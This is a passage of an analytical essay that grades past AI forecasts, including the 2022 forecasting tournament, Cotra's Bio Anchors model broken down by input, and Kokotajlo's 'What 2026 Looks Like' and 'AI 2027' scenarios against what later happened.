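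Participants with low forecasts mostly took current costs and multiplied them by a modest factor. One team wrote that costs seemed "stuck in the $10M figure for the last few years". Another found that a widely discussed trend implied a training run of $0.2–1.5 billion in 2021, whereas GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had cost only $4.6 million. This was a good reason to reject that trend but a poor reason to expect flat costs, because costs could still rise quickly without keeping up with the trend.

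Teams also argued that money would run short. One noted that Meta and Google were cutting back and that "easy money" might be over. Another suggested that companies had been showing off with large models and would soon become more sensible. These arguments were badly wrong, as investment in AI infrastructure is now on track to exceed even Aschenbrenner's projection for 2026. The industry's cutbacks in 2022 were a poor guide to what companies would pay once they saw commercial promise.

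A subtler argument was that cheaper computing and better algorithms would make training less expensive. The premise was sound. In December 2022, Epoch estimated from past data that the computation needed for a given result halved about every nine months. But when costs fall, a company can either save money or train a stronger model for the same money, and the participants who expected savings had to assume that companies would save.

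Some teams thought that developers were running out of text. Earlier in 2022, the AI company DeepMind had shown with its model Chinchilla that many language models were too large for the amount of data used to train them. One team inferred that developers would build smaller models, and that GPT-4 "will likely not be significantly larger than Chinchilla". OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's size, but Steinhardt thought it was probably larger than Google's Minerva, which was several times the size of Chinchilla. The prediction was therefore probably wrong, but unlike most of the other arguments, it was specific enough to check within months.

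Teams that expected advanced AI to be delayed cited the field's poor forecasting record, such as failed predictions by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. They also doubted that scaling laws, the regular improvements researchers observe as models get more computation and data, would continue to hold. The first argument relied on decades of predictions about human-level AI, but a much more relevant record was available for benchmarks, where forecasters had expected too little progress. Forecasters commissioned by Steinhardt in 2021 expected the best MATH score to be 12.7% by mid-2022, and it was about 50%. One XPT participant cited this result as a warning not to underestimate progress again.

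That warning was sound for the next question of the same kind. But it included no mechanism, so a forecaster who relied on it alone could not tell when progress was about to slow.

A reader could have marked some forecasts down in October 2022, without waiting for later evidence. A few participants forecasting the price of computing hardware unknowingly used old data, so they predicted that the lowest future price would be higher than the price at the time.

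### Why others expected fast progress

The best argument for higher training costs was commercial. One team pointed to "strong competition between players with deep pockets", and another expected companies to spend more as AI began to earn money. Both things happened, and the companies' revenue later exceeded even Cotra and Wildeford's forecasts.

The team that made the argument about earnings still had a median forecast of only $25 million for 2024, less than half of Epoch's estimate for 2023. Its argument supported the members whose forecasts were above that median. So a correct argument in a team's rationale doesn't prove that the team's forecast reflected it.

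Other arguments for fast progress had little to do with the results. Some teams thought quantum computing might speed up AI development. One team imagined very large budgets coming from an international project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, or from a contest between China and the United States. Language models running on conventional chips produced the gains of 2022 to 2025, and companies paid for most of the work. Anyone who gave high probabilities because of quantum computing was right by epistemic luck.

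The rationales don't connect arguments to individual forecasts, so nobody can remove the lucky participants and score the rest. The experts' higher average may have come mainly from people who had followed recent research, or a few enthusiasts for speculative technology may have raised it.

Recent news may account for some of the difference between the AI experts and the superforecasters in the first round. In July 2022, Minerva raised the best MATH score from about 7% to 50%. The superforecasters' first-round forecasts for 2024 had a 95th percentile of 55%, only slightly above Minerva's score. Google announced Minerva close to the deadline, and Steinhardt suggests that the AI experts may have done better in that round because they had heard about it in time. Hearing the news early would be evidential luck. Steinhardt also allows that some superforecasters may have run out of time.

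The superforecasters revised upwards by October, when everyone could have known about Minerva. They still gave the final result only a 9.3% chance, so the news can't explain the whole gap.

### A forecaster who graded his own reasons

The fullest comparison of reasons with results for these benchmarks comes from outside the tournament. In July 2022, Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who studies machine learning, published forecasts for MATH and MMLU and explained where he expected the gains to come from. A year later he graded both the forecasts and the explanation.

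He forecast the numbers well. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so he had been slightly too optimistic about MATH and slightly too pessimistic about MMLU.

His reasons for his MATH forecast were less consistently right. He had listed several possible improvements and thought some of them would together add about 14 percentage points. The score rose by 18 points, to 69.6%, when OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4 further on mathematics.

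| What Steinhardt expected | What he concluded a year later |
|---|---|
| A larger, better-trained model would add about 6 points | GPT-4 probably did, but he had forgotten that larger models also get more data |
| Further training on more mathematical text would help | The researchers used 1.5 billion words and word-pieces, against 26 billion for Minerva, so this probably didn't contribute |
| Better step-by-step reasoning would help | It probably added about 8 points, but through training on worked solutions, when he had mainly been thinking of how people use a finished model |

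He called this reasoning good but not great. For MMLU, he had expected general improvements in language models to matter more than work aimed at the test, and GPT-4 set the record without special training for it. He rated that reasoning fairly good.

Two forecasts are a very small sample, as Steinhardt says, and he was grading his own work. Some of the attributions are guesses, because OpenAI had revealed little about how it trained GPT-4. Still, he found errors that he could not have seen from a score alone. Forgetting the gain from extra data and expecting a gain from more mathematical text were errors in opposite directions, and such errors can cancel out and leave an accurate total. The results also give some support to the XPT participants who doubted that scale alone would be enough, since training on worked solutions seems to have added more to the MATH score than Steinhardt had expected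 from a larger model.

Steinhardt also compared the tournament's two groups in 2023, before their questions had resolved. In place of the actual results, he used the latest Metaculus crowd forecast, which had an extra year of information. It gave a 50% chance that the MMLU score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 30% chance that it would exceed the AI experts'. For MATH, the chances were 25% and 15%. With well-calibrated forecasts, each of these chances should be about 5%, so both groups already looked too cautious, the superforecasters more so. The 2025 scoring ranked the two groups in the same order.

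*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports from Steinhardt's experiment that machine-learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. Steinhardt says he found the first year's experts by talking to people informally in hallways, whereas the second year's had entered a tournament with some money at stake. He suggests that the entrants may have been better informed and probably tried harder, so the improvement may not mean that researchers learned from their mistakes.

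### Simple rules and views on risk

Across all 38 resolved questions, the experts' advantage disappears. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily explain. Both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

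Individual participants failed to beat two rules that require no knowledge of the subject: predicting that nothing will change, and predicting that the current trend will continue. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

The trend rule matters because, unlike general optimism about technology, it can predict fast progress in one field and slow progress in another. But many of the 38 questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on those. So the overall result doesn't show that the trend rule would have beaten the AI experts on MATH.

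Forecasters also have to choose which trend to extend, and for how long. Another question was how much less computation developers would need to train an image classifier than they had needed for AlexNet, a landmark system from 2012. The amount needed had fallen 44-fold over seven years. Some participants projected this rate forward and got a factor of 382 by 2024 and 9,768 by 2030. Others replied that such a rate is hard to sustain and usually falls back towards the average. This was the same disagreement as the one between the trend follower and the forecaster who keeps to the old average, and the rationales didn't contain much evidence about whether this trend would continue or slow.

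The correlations between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Short-run accuracy therefore did not show whose views about long-run dangers to trust, although the organisers had hoped it would.

This is a reason not to cite the AI results as support for the experts' views on risk, but it is weak evidence that accuracy and those views are unrelated. The analysis measures accuracy across all subjects. Someone who expected fast progress everywhere would have scored better on AI and worse on climate technology, so the overall score could hide a link between accuracy on AI and beliefs about its dangers. A correlation using only the AI questions would avoid this problem, but it would rest on a few results that shared a cause.

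The long-run forecasts also contained inconsistencies that luck can't explain. Hadshar reports that in a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a median probability of 3.75% that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, but only 3% that it would do so by 2100. Any such year by 2070 would also count for 2100, so the second probability can't be lower. The experts made the same mistake, giving 16% for 2070 and 10% for 2100. If the forecasters' answers depended this much on how a question was put, their reasons probably didn't determine the numbers very closely.

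More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including new ones on hydrogen and air capture that will test the climate experts' optimism again. Another is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the five AI experts gave it 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1 (0.99 divided by 0.91).

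## The Bio Anchors report graded part by part

The tournament teams mixed many arguments in their rationales, so a reader can rarely tell which argument led to which number. A quantitative model is easier to check because its author has to write down every input and the rule that combines them. Readers can then score each input separately from the final answer (component grading).

Ajeya Cotra built the best-known model of this kind in 2020, when she was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work. In her report, known as Bio Anchors, she estimated when developers would be able to afford to train transformative AI, AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Scott Alexander's essay *Biological Anchors* (2022) gives her results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

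Alexander returned to the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) and concluded that Cotra had been right about most of the hard parts, but that a date in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible. Transformative AI had not yet arrived, so he compared her date with other people's forecasts, which mostly ran from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Several of her inputs, however, concern quantities that researchers have measured since 2020.

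### How the model works

Cotra measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. Training GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP.

She first estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody knew, so she took several guesses from biology, which she called anchors. Three of them assume a neural network comparable to the human brain and differ in the horizon, roughly the length of the tasks the network must learn to plan and carry out. Longer tasks take more computation to learn from because the network has to do more work before it gets feedback on whether it succeeded.

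| Anchor | Basis of the guess | Median requirement in 2020, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a human brain computes while growing up | 10²⁸ |
| Short horizon | A brain-like network learning tasks that take seconds | 10³¹ |
| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ |
| Medium horizon | A brain-like network learning tasks of intermediate length | 3 × 10³⁴ |
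| Long horizon | A brain-like network learning tasks that take up to years | 10³⁸ |
| Evolution | What all animal brains computed over the course of evolution | 10⁴¹ |

Cotra gave each anchor a spread of possible values and a weight, and combined them into one probability distribution. According to Epoch AI, the anchors together received 90% of the weight, and the other 10% allowed for the possibility that all of them were far too low.

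The remaining steps concern what a developer can afford. If a company spends S dollars on a training run and each dollar buys F FLOP, the run uses S × F. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for the same result by a factor A. Transformative AI becomes affordable when

S × F × A ≥ R,

where R is the requirement with 2020 algorithms. The left-hand side is the effective compute. All three of its factors grow over time, and the probability of affordable transformative AI by a given year is the share of the distribution for R that effective compute has reached by then.

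Tom Davidson extended the model in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, adding the effect of AI systems that help with AI research. Alexander says this moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

### Where the missing years went

In 2025, John Crox published a report card on Davidson's model, using Epoch's measurements of what had happened since 2020. Most of his criticisms also apply to Bio Anchors, and Alexander used them to grade it. Cotra and Davidson had both come close on the growth of spending and the falling price of computation. They had left out the length of training runs, which also grew. Their large error was in algorithmic progress, where they expected a gain of about 1.3 times a year, while Epoch measured a gain of 3 times a year.

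Alexander says that Bio Anchors predicted effective compute would grow 3.6 times a year, and that it grew about 10.7 times. Dividing 3.6 by 1.3 gives the predicted growth in computation alone, about 2.8 times a year. Epoch put the actual growth in computation at 3.6 times a year, which happens to equal the predicted growth in effective compute.

Alexander puts the gap between GPT-3 and transformative AI at about twelve orders of magnitude of effective compute. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, closing the gap takes 12 / log₁₀(g) years. The table corrects one input at a time.

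| | Computation | Algorithms | Effective compute | Years to cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | 2.8 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 21.6 |
| Computation corrected | 3.6 | 1.3 | 4.7 | 17.9 |
| Algorithms corrected | 2.8 | 3.0 | 8.3 | 13.1 |
| Both corrected | 3.6 | 3.0 | 10.7 | 11.7 |

Correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone moves the forecast 8.5 years earlier, and correcting the estimate of computation alone moves it 3.7 years earlier. Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the shortfall in yearly growth, measured in orders of magnitude. This supports Alexander's view that one badly estimated parameter caused most of the error.

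Counting from 2020, however, these figures give 2042 and 2032, so the first row doesn't reproduce Cotra's median of 2052. The figures assume constant growth, but in her report spending grows more slowly after 2025 and eventually levels off at about 1% of the largest economy's output, and each anchor limits how much algorithms can improve. Her assumptions account for much of the difference, and they concern years that nobody can check yet.

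The expected growth rate is also less certain than the table suggests. Crox's figure for Davidson's original model was about 2.5 times a year, and at that rate the crossing takes about 30 years.

### A second correction

Alexander reports that when Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, the model dated artificial general intelligence to 2030. But Crox had made two changes, only one of which used Epoch's growth rates. That change alone moved the model's date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034.

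Crox also cut the computation required for full automation from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³², assuming that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson's model has a fixed distance between automating 1% of tasks and automating all of them, so a higher starting point means full automation needs less computation. The lower requirement alone moved the date to 2032, and the two changes together gave late 2028. The date of 2030 is an average over three scenarios, in which full automation comes in 2026, in 2027 or 2028, and in 2035.

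About half of the total change therefore came from Crox's estimate of what current AI could do, which he admitted was hard to base on data. The report card is good evidence that Davidson's growth rates were too low, but weaker evidence that the right rates would have produced the right date.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, had identified the requirement as the problem from early on. In a comment on *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), the post in which Cotra released her work, he called the work the best thing anyone had written on the subject. But he thought the distribution for the requirement should be substantially lower. He later recalled going through her spreadsheet, changing each parameter to the value he believed, and getting a median of about 2030.

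Either correcting the growth rate or lowering the requirement gives a forecast of roughly 2030. If transformative AI arrives in 2030, the date alone will not show which input was wrong. Researchers can measure growth rates now, but they cannot measure the requirement until somebody meets it.

Alexander is only partly right that the choice of horizon matters little over a distance of twelve orders of magnitude. At the growth Cotra expected, each factor of ten in the requirement adds 1.8 years. The short-horizon and long-horizon anchors are seven orders of magnitude apart, which makes a difference of nearly 13 years, more than the whole error from algorithmic progress.

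### Why the algorithmic estimate was too low

Cotra had warned readers that she had done very little research on this input and had spent less time on it than on any other main component. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the computation needed to match the image classifier AlexNet had fallen 44-fold over seven years, halving about every 16 months. The study also reported that the running time of software for a standard set of optimisation problems had halved about every 13 months.

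She then assumed slower rates, because researchers could not aim directly at transformative AI the way they could aim at a clear benchmark for AlexNet's task. Transformative AI might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement. Depending on the anchor, she assumed that the requirement would halve every two to three and a half years.

If she had used the 16-month figure unchanged, the crossing in the table would have taken 18 years instead of 21.6. Her adjustment accounts for 3.6 of the 8.5 years attributed to algorithmic progress, and the study accounts for the other 4.9. The only other systematic study she knew of, from 2013, mostly predated the deep learning boom, and a colleague's reading of it suggested a similar or slightly slower pace.

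Her reason for the adjustment was sensible, but it led her to adjust in the wrong direction. According to Alexander, later research showed that measured progress differs by a factor of ten between easy tasks and hard ones. By 2019, matching AlexNet's performance was an easy task, and researchers had already found most of the simple improvements for it, while many more remained to be found at the frontier.

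Kokotajlo had made a related argument that measuring efficiency on existing benchmarks misses the arrival of new abilities. In early 2023, Hadshar weighed this argument against Cotra's and guessed that Cotra's was stronger. She still shortened Cotra's halving times by 35%, mainly because of Epoch's newer estimate of nine months.

Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that the model was overconfident because Cotra had entered algorithmic efficiency and the price of computation as single values rather than ranges. Using ranges would have made the result reflect the doubts she expressed in writing. If she had given a one-in-four chance to a threefold gain each year, the simple calculation above would have given at least a one-in-four chance of finishing the crossing by about 2033. Hobbhahn also correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she had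 assumed, although he had two more years of data.

### Choosing the yardstick

All of these grades are based on the assumption that algorithmic progress is 3 times a year, which Epoch AI describes as the rate at which new training techniques and better data make models cheaper to develop. Other recent estimates are 6 times a year, and some are between 16 and 60. The next table varies only this rate and keeps the growth of computation at 3.6 times a year.

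| Algorithmic progress per year | Effective compute per year | Years to cross twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.7 | 11.7 |
| 6 | 21.6 | 9.0 |
| 16 | 58 | 6.8 |
| 60 | 216 | 5.1 |

The higher the true rate, the worse Cotra's estimate of it looks. At 60 times a year, effective compute would have covered the whole distance by about 2025, but in February 2026 Alexander was still writing about artificial general intelligence as something to come. If that rate is right, her requirement of twelve orders of magnitude was probably too low, and its grade has to fall along with the grade for algorithms. Her two errors would then have partly offset each other.

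An example from chess shows why the estimates differ so much. In *Biological Anchors*, Alexander quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who compared the program that won the 1995 computer world championship with a modern one. Modern software could have won in 1995 with about 50 times less computation, a gain of only 1.2 times a year over two decades. Software progress looks far larger when measured by the 2015 standard of play, because the old program would not reach that standard with any practical amount of computation. Both results are correct because they measure progress against different standards of play.

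Measurements of language models have the same difficulty. The transformer, the design behind today's models, beats older designs at large scale but not at small scale, so a comparison between small models can understate the gain. Other techniques help only one family of models, so counting them can overstate the gain. A grader should choose the measure that matches the forecast. Cotra's forecast was about a system more capable than any that existed, which favours measures taken at the frontier, where no older method provides a baseline.

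### Cotra and the tournament participants

The participants in the 2022 tournament forecast some of the same quantities, and Hadshar compared their answers with Cotra's. They differed most clearly on spending. Cotra forecast a $1 billion training run by 2025, with $300 million as a conservative figure. The superforecasters' median for the end of 2024 was $35 million. Epoch estimates that the training run for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, cost about $400 million.

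Cotra's main forecast was 2.5 times too high when measured against that model. The superforecasters' forecast was more than 11 times too low, even though they made it two years later. Cotra's forecasts for earlier years were also too high. She expected a $20 million training run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run a year later, but GPT-3 had cost $4.6 million. She thought unreleased models might cost several times as much as published ones, which would explain part of the difference.

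Cotra's reasoning about money was also better. She asked what a company would pay if it expected a very valuable product, while many participants started from current costs.

Hadshar expected the participants' forecasts of algorithmic progress to be closer to the truth than Cotra's. The comparison is loose, because the tournament question was about image classifiers in 2024 and 2030, not transformative AI. But if Hadshar was right, the participants were more accurate than Cotra on the input that added the most error to her forecast.

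The participants would still have done worse than Cotra overall. Replacing her figures for spending, price and algorithms with theirs moves the model's median from about 2050 to about 2090, mainly because they expected so little growth in spending. That error outweighed their better estimate of another component. Someone who graded only the final dates would miss that the participants may have known something useful that Cotra didn't.

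### Errors that cancel

Critics made fun of some of the anchors. For the evolution anchor, Cotra added up the computation in the nervous systems of all animals over hundreds of millions of years, and nearly all of it came from nematodes, tiny worms. Alexander accepts that several anchors now look wrong. AI systems can already do most tasks that take a person seconds, but they haven't transformed the world. A horizon of years also seems unnecessary, because people can split most long projects into shorter pieces.

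He says this made almost no difference, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. The model's results barely change if you keep only the most plausible anchor, a brain-like network with a horizon of hours to days.

In the table of anchors, the lifetime anchor's median is about 6.5 orders of magnitude below the medium-horizon anchor's, and the evolution anchor's is about 6.5 above it. The short-horizon and long-horizon medians are each about 3.5 orders of magnitude away, also on opposite sides. The median of a mixture depends on how much weight lies on each side of it and hardly at all on how far away that weight is, so Cotra could have made the evolution anchor ten thousand times larger without noticeably moving her median.

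Two errors that cancel in this way are called compensating errors, and a grader who looks only at the total will miss them. Averaging several rough estimates is a sound method if their errors are independent and each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, so a forecaster who uses it can expect errors to cancel on the next question too. But if Cotra could just as easily have left out the evolution anchor and kept the lifetime one, the balance was luck. Alexander considers both possibilities and says it is "still hard to tell."

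One reply to him is that the method itself is suspect. If a procedure produces absurd estimates at both ends, readers have little reason to trust its middle estimates, even if the absurdities balance. This is a fair objection to using the anchors as evidence for the middle value. It has less force if the middle value has independent support. Alexander thinks it does, because it fits how far AI has come since 2020 and how far it still seems to have to go, though he acknowledges that judging how far it has to go is largely subjective.

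The extreme low and high anchors also cancel out only in the median. They still widen the forecast, and the high ones help explain why Cotra left about a 20% chance that transformative AI would not come by 2100.

The balance between low and high anchors also doesn't last, because the low ones can fail first. If effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, it would have reached about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2026, past the median of the lifetime anchor. Nobody will be able to test the evolution anchor for many years. A forecaster who automatically dropped each anchor as it failed would keep moving the median later, even if the middle anchor was right.

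*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, each predicted human-level AI in the late 2020s. Forecasters of that period estimated when computers would match the amount of computing a brain does. They left out the much larger amount needed for training, which should have made their dates too early. If human-level AI does arrive around 2030, Kurzweil and Legg will have come closer than Cotra despite using a cruder model, presumably because some other error made their dates later by about as much.

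### Yudkowsky and the next paradigm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of AI, attacked the report in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that the brain's computation is a poor guide to what an artificial system will need, since the two may work in very different ways. He also expected basic changes in how people build AI that no smooth rate of algorithmic progress could represent, so he thought Cotra's date was probably too late. *Biological Anchors* reports that he once gave half-serious even odds on 2030.

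His conclusion has held up well so far, since most forecasters Alexander considers now expect earlier dates than Cotra did. His reasons have a mixed record. Alexander says that no new paradigm has arrived and that progress has come mainly from building larger data centres, as Cotra expected.

Some readers replied that the kind of upheaval Yudkowsky had in mind has happened. Since 2024, developers have improved results by letting models compute for longer before they answer, a method called test-time compute. By one estimate, GPT-5 used less than ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, so some of its improvement must have come from elsewhere. Each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Others answered that test-time compute quickly becomes expensive and can't replace larger training runs for long. Alexander calls it a kink in the trend, too small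 to count as such an upheaval.

Yudkowsky did not say in 2021 what would count as a new paradigm, which makes this harder to settle, but his essay does contain one specific test. He pointed out that Cotra's rate implied algorithms had become only about 50 times more efficient since 2006 (1.3 to the power of 15 is 51). Anyone with 50 times the computing power should then have been able to match the AI of 2021 using methods from 2006, before deep learning took off, which he found absurd. A defender replied that each method benefits from extra computation only up to a point, and that new methods mainly allow the scaling to continue. Even so, Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's rate was too low, and it later proved to be the most inaccurate input. He deserves more credit for this argument than for predicting a new paradigm.

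Alexander also credits Yudkowsky with a broader argument. Either deep learning would succeed quickly, or researchers would have three decades to find something better, and both possibilities point to a date before 2050. The first seems to be happening. But someone could have made the same argument in 1988, when the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010. Either computers would improve as Moravec expected, or somebody would find a better approach sooner. Anyone who concluded from this that human-level AI would arrive before 2010 would have been badly wrong. Yudkowsky did offer a reason why Cotra's case differed from Moravec's. Moravec had ignored the computation needed for training, whereas Cotra included it, and Yudkowsky expected new methods to learn more efficiently, as a child does compared with evolution. Anyone who reuses his argument on another forecast has to check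 that such a reason applies there too.

Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, gave a different defense of the report in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. If the report was meant to show that transformative AI would probably come before some date this century, it still looks sound. But a loose bound earns less credit than a precise date because it is easier to get right. Many people also used 2050 as an estimate rather than a bound.

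### A better aside than main argument

The blogger nostalgebraist objected to the report's dependence on Moore's law, the trend toward cheaper and denser chips. He thought the model's conclusion came essentially from assuming that this trend would continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper for long enough, people will be able to afford any computing requirement.

Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions and that the model was still useful because it turned this one into a date. Chips have continued to improve about as Cotra expected, and if AI arrives around 2030, it won't matter whether Moore's law fails in 2045. So the main argument was right that the forecast depends on that assumption, but the assumption has not caused the error.

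Nostalgebraist also pointed out, almost in passing, that Cotra had done little work on algorithmic progress and had relied on one paper about image classifiers. He complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things. This was correct, and anyone could have checked it in the report. But he concluded only that readers should trust the numbers less, without saying whether the dates were too early or too late. A sceptic who expected nothing before 2100 could have cited the same passage. He deserves credit for identifying a weakness in the model, but not for forecasting faster progress.

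### Did the date come first?

Grading the report part by part assumes that the inputs produced the answer. Some of Alexander's readers suspected that social pressure had more or less determined a respectable date first, and that the inputs were chosen to fit it. They suggested that if Cotra had used the right rate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else to compensate. Yudkowsky had raised a similar suspicion with what he called Platt's law, that people always predict strong AI about thirty years ahead, and Cotra's median of 32 years fits that pattern.

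Alexander answered that she had little room to choose, because only one suitable study of algorithmic progress existed. A reader replied that in 2022 she had moved her median to about 2040 by making about five changes, none of which simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress. In 2020, therefore, she had other ways to reach an earlier date. She had also written that the changes came mostly from thinking and talking to people rather than from events. If the reader's account is right, she moved in the right direction without correcting the input that was most wrong.

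The direction of the errors is only weak evidence of whether Cotra was protecting a late date. A forecaster doing so would tend to make errors that push the date later, and Alexander notes that the smaller errors in the growth rates were all in the same direction as the large one. But there were only four growth rates (spending, price, length of training runs and algorithms), and if each was equally likely to be too high or too low, all four would agree one time in eight. Cotra also erred towards an earlier date when she expected a $1 billion training run by 2025.

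## Two published scenarios graded: "What 2026 Looks Like" and "AI 2027"

Nobody can score the main answer in Cotra's report until transformative AI arrives. A scenario can be checked much sooner, because it is a story about the future with dated events, many of them only months away. Kokotajlo, who had thought Cotra's requirement too high, wrote one in 2021 and another, with several co-authors, in 2025.

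### The 2021 scenario

In *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo described each year from 2022 to 2026 as realistically as he could. He wrote it before ChatGPT existed, when GPT-3 was the leading language model. In his story, models grow and learn to handle images as well as text, and chatbots become popular. Developers link copies of a model into "bureaucracies" that do impressive things unreliably. By 2024, companies are refining the models they have instead of training bigger ones.

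*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded the claims about 2022, 2023 and 2024. The evaluator scored each claim's correctness as 0 if it was plainly wrong, 1 if ambiguous or nearly right, and 2 if plainly right, and separately scored how difficult the claim had been to make.

| Difficulty mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | People generally knew it already |
| 2 | Experts agreed on it |
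| 3 | Speculative, but in line with a trend |
| 4 | Beyond the trend, or unusually detailed |
| 5 | Prescient, with no trend to follow |

A claim's "smartness" is the product of its two marks, with a maximum of 10. The research group Arb had used the same measure to grade well-known futurists.

| Grade | Claims about 2022 | Claims about 2023 | Claims about 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
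| Plainly right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Ambiguous or partly right | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Plainly wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| All claims | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

The evaluation's printed totals for ambiguous and wrong claims, 8 and 6, are added incorrectly. More than half the claims were plainly right, though the share fell from seven in nine for 2022 to seven in sixteen for 2024. The evaluator reported an average correctness of 1.43, but the counts in the table give 1.34. Average smartness was 3.37. In Arb's study, Isaac Asimov scored 0.82 for correctness and 2.50 for smartness, but his predictions were for 36 years ahead on average.

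One of the most accurate predictions was that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A reader pointed to Grok-2, which was trained that year with about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Kokotajlo also predicted that the models of 2024 would not be substantially bigger than those of 2023, and the evaluator marked this as correct.

He wrongly predicted that excitement would fade in 2024, on the grounds that chatbots would already have won most of the users they were going to get. He also expected the chip shortage to ease because the industry would have built many new factories. According to the evaluation, seven opened between 2022 and 2024, but only three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced ones.

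Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists other misses. Kokotajlo predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025. Both happened in late 2022. The evaluator also thought that he had underestimated AI's abilities. These errors, and his correct prediction that models would stop growing for a while, make it unlikely that he scored well just by predicting fast progress.

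The marks are rough. The evaluator spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. The smartness measure favours bold claims. A near miss on a claim of difficulty 5 earns 5 points, while being plainly right about something experts agreed on earns only 4, and a bold claim that fails loses no points. A forecaster who overreacts to every signal could do well on this scale. All of Kokotajlo's plainly wrong claims had a difficulty of at least 3.

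### A good model or early attention

When *AI 2027* came out, Thane (2025) asked Kokotajlo whether his 2021 predictions were unusually good or were fairly basic ones about things nobody else was watching. The answer matters for the new scenario because many people now watch the same trends, so any advantage from watching them early will have shrunk.

The evaluation's averages suggest early attention as the explanation. Dividing average smartness by average correctness (3.37 / 1.43) gives the average difficulty of the claims, weighted by correctness. The result is about 2.4, between "experts agreed on it" and "in line with a trend". However, the evaluator judged difficulty in 2025, and predictions tend to look easier once they have come true.

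Kokotajlo recalls that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic had told him the 2021 scenario seemed about right. He didn't accept that their agreement made it less of an achievement. In his experience, the best way to predict well is to watch the right things before others do and then extrapolate simply.

He has a point. Someone who chose to watch language models in 2021 because their performance rose predictably with size had a reason that explains the later success, so the success wasn't epistemic luck. But that reason supports new forecasts only where there is a trend to extend. Kokotajlo told Thane that this is why *AI 2027* was more speculative than the earlier scenario. *AI 2027* covers about two years of ordinary growth and then an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. The 2021 scenario didn't include an intelligence explosion, so its record is little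 evidence of whether Kokotajlo can forecast one.

### How AI 2027 scored

The AI Futures Project, a group that includes Kokotajlo and Lifland, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds AI agents to speed up its own research. The first, Agent-1, makes research 1.5 times as fast by early 2026. The speed-up reaches 1.9 times by the end of that year. In 2027 the agents take over the research and rapidly become superintelligent. *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025) dates the scenario's fully self-improving AI to June 2027.

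Kokotajlo and Lifland called themselves "highly uncertain" when they announced AI 2027, and they did not mean it as a set of confident predictions. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, the dates were earlier than its authors' medians.

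In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each quantity, it estimated how fast the world was moving compared with the scenario. A pace of 50% means a change took twice as long as in the scenario.

| | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
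| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Overall, they put the pace at about 65%, averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions would have made their scenario look better, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 were about computation, which they considered less informative than predictions about what AI could do.

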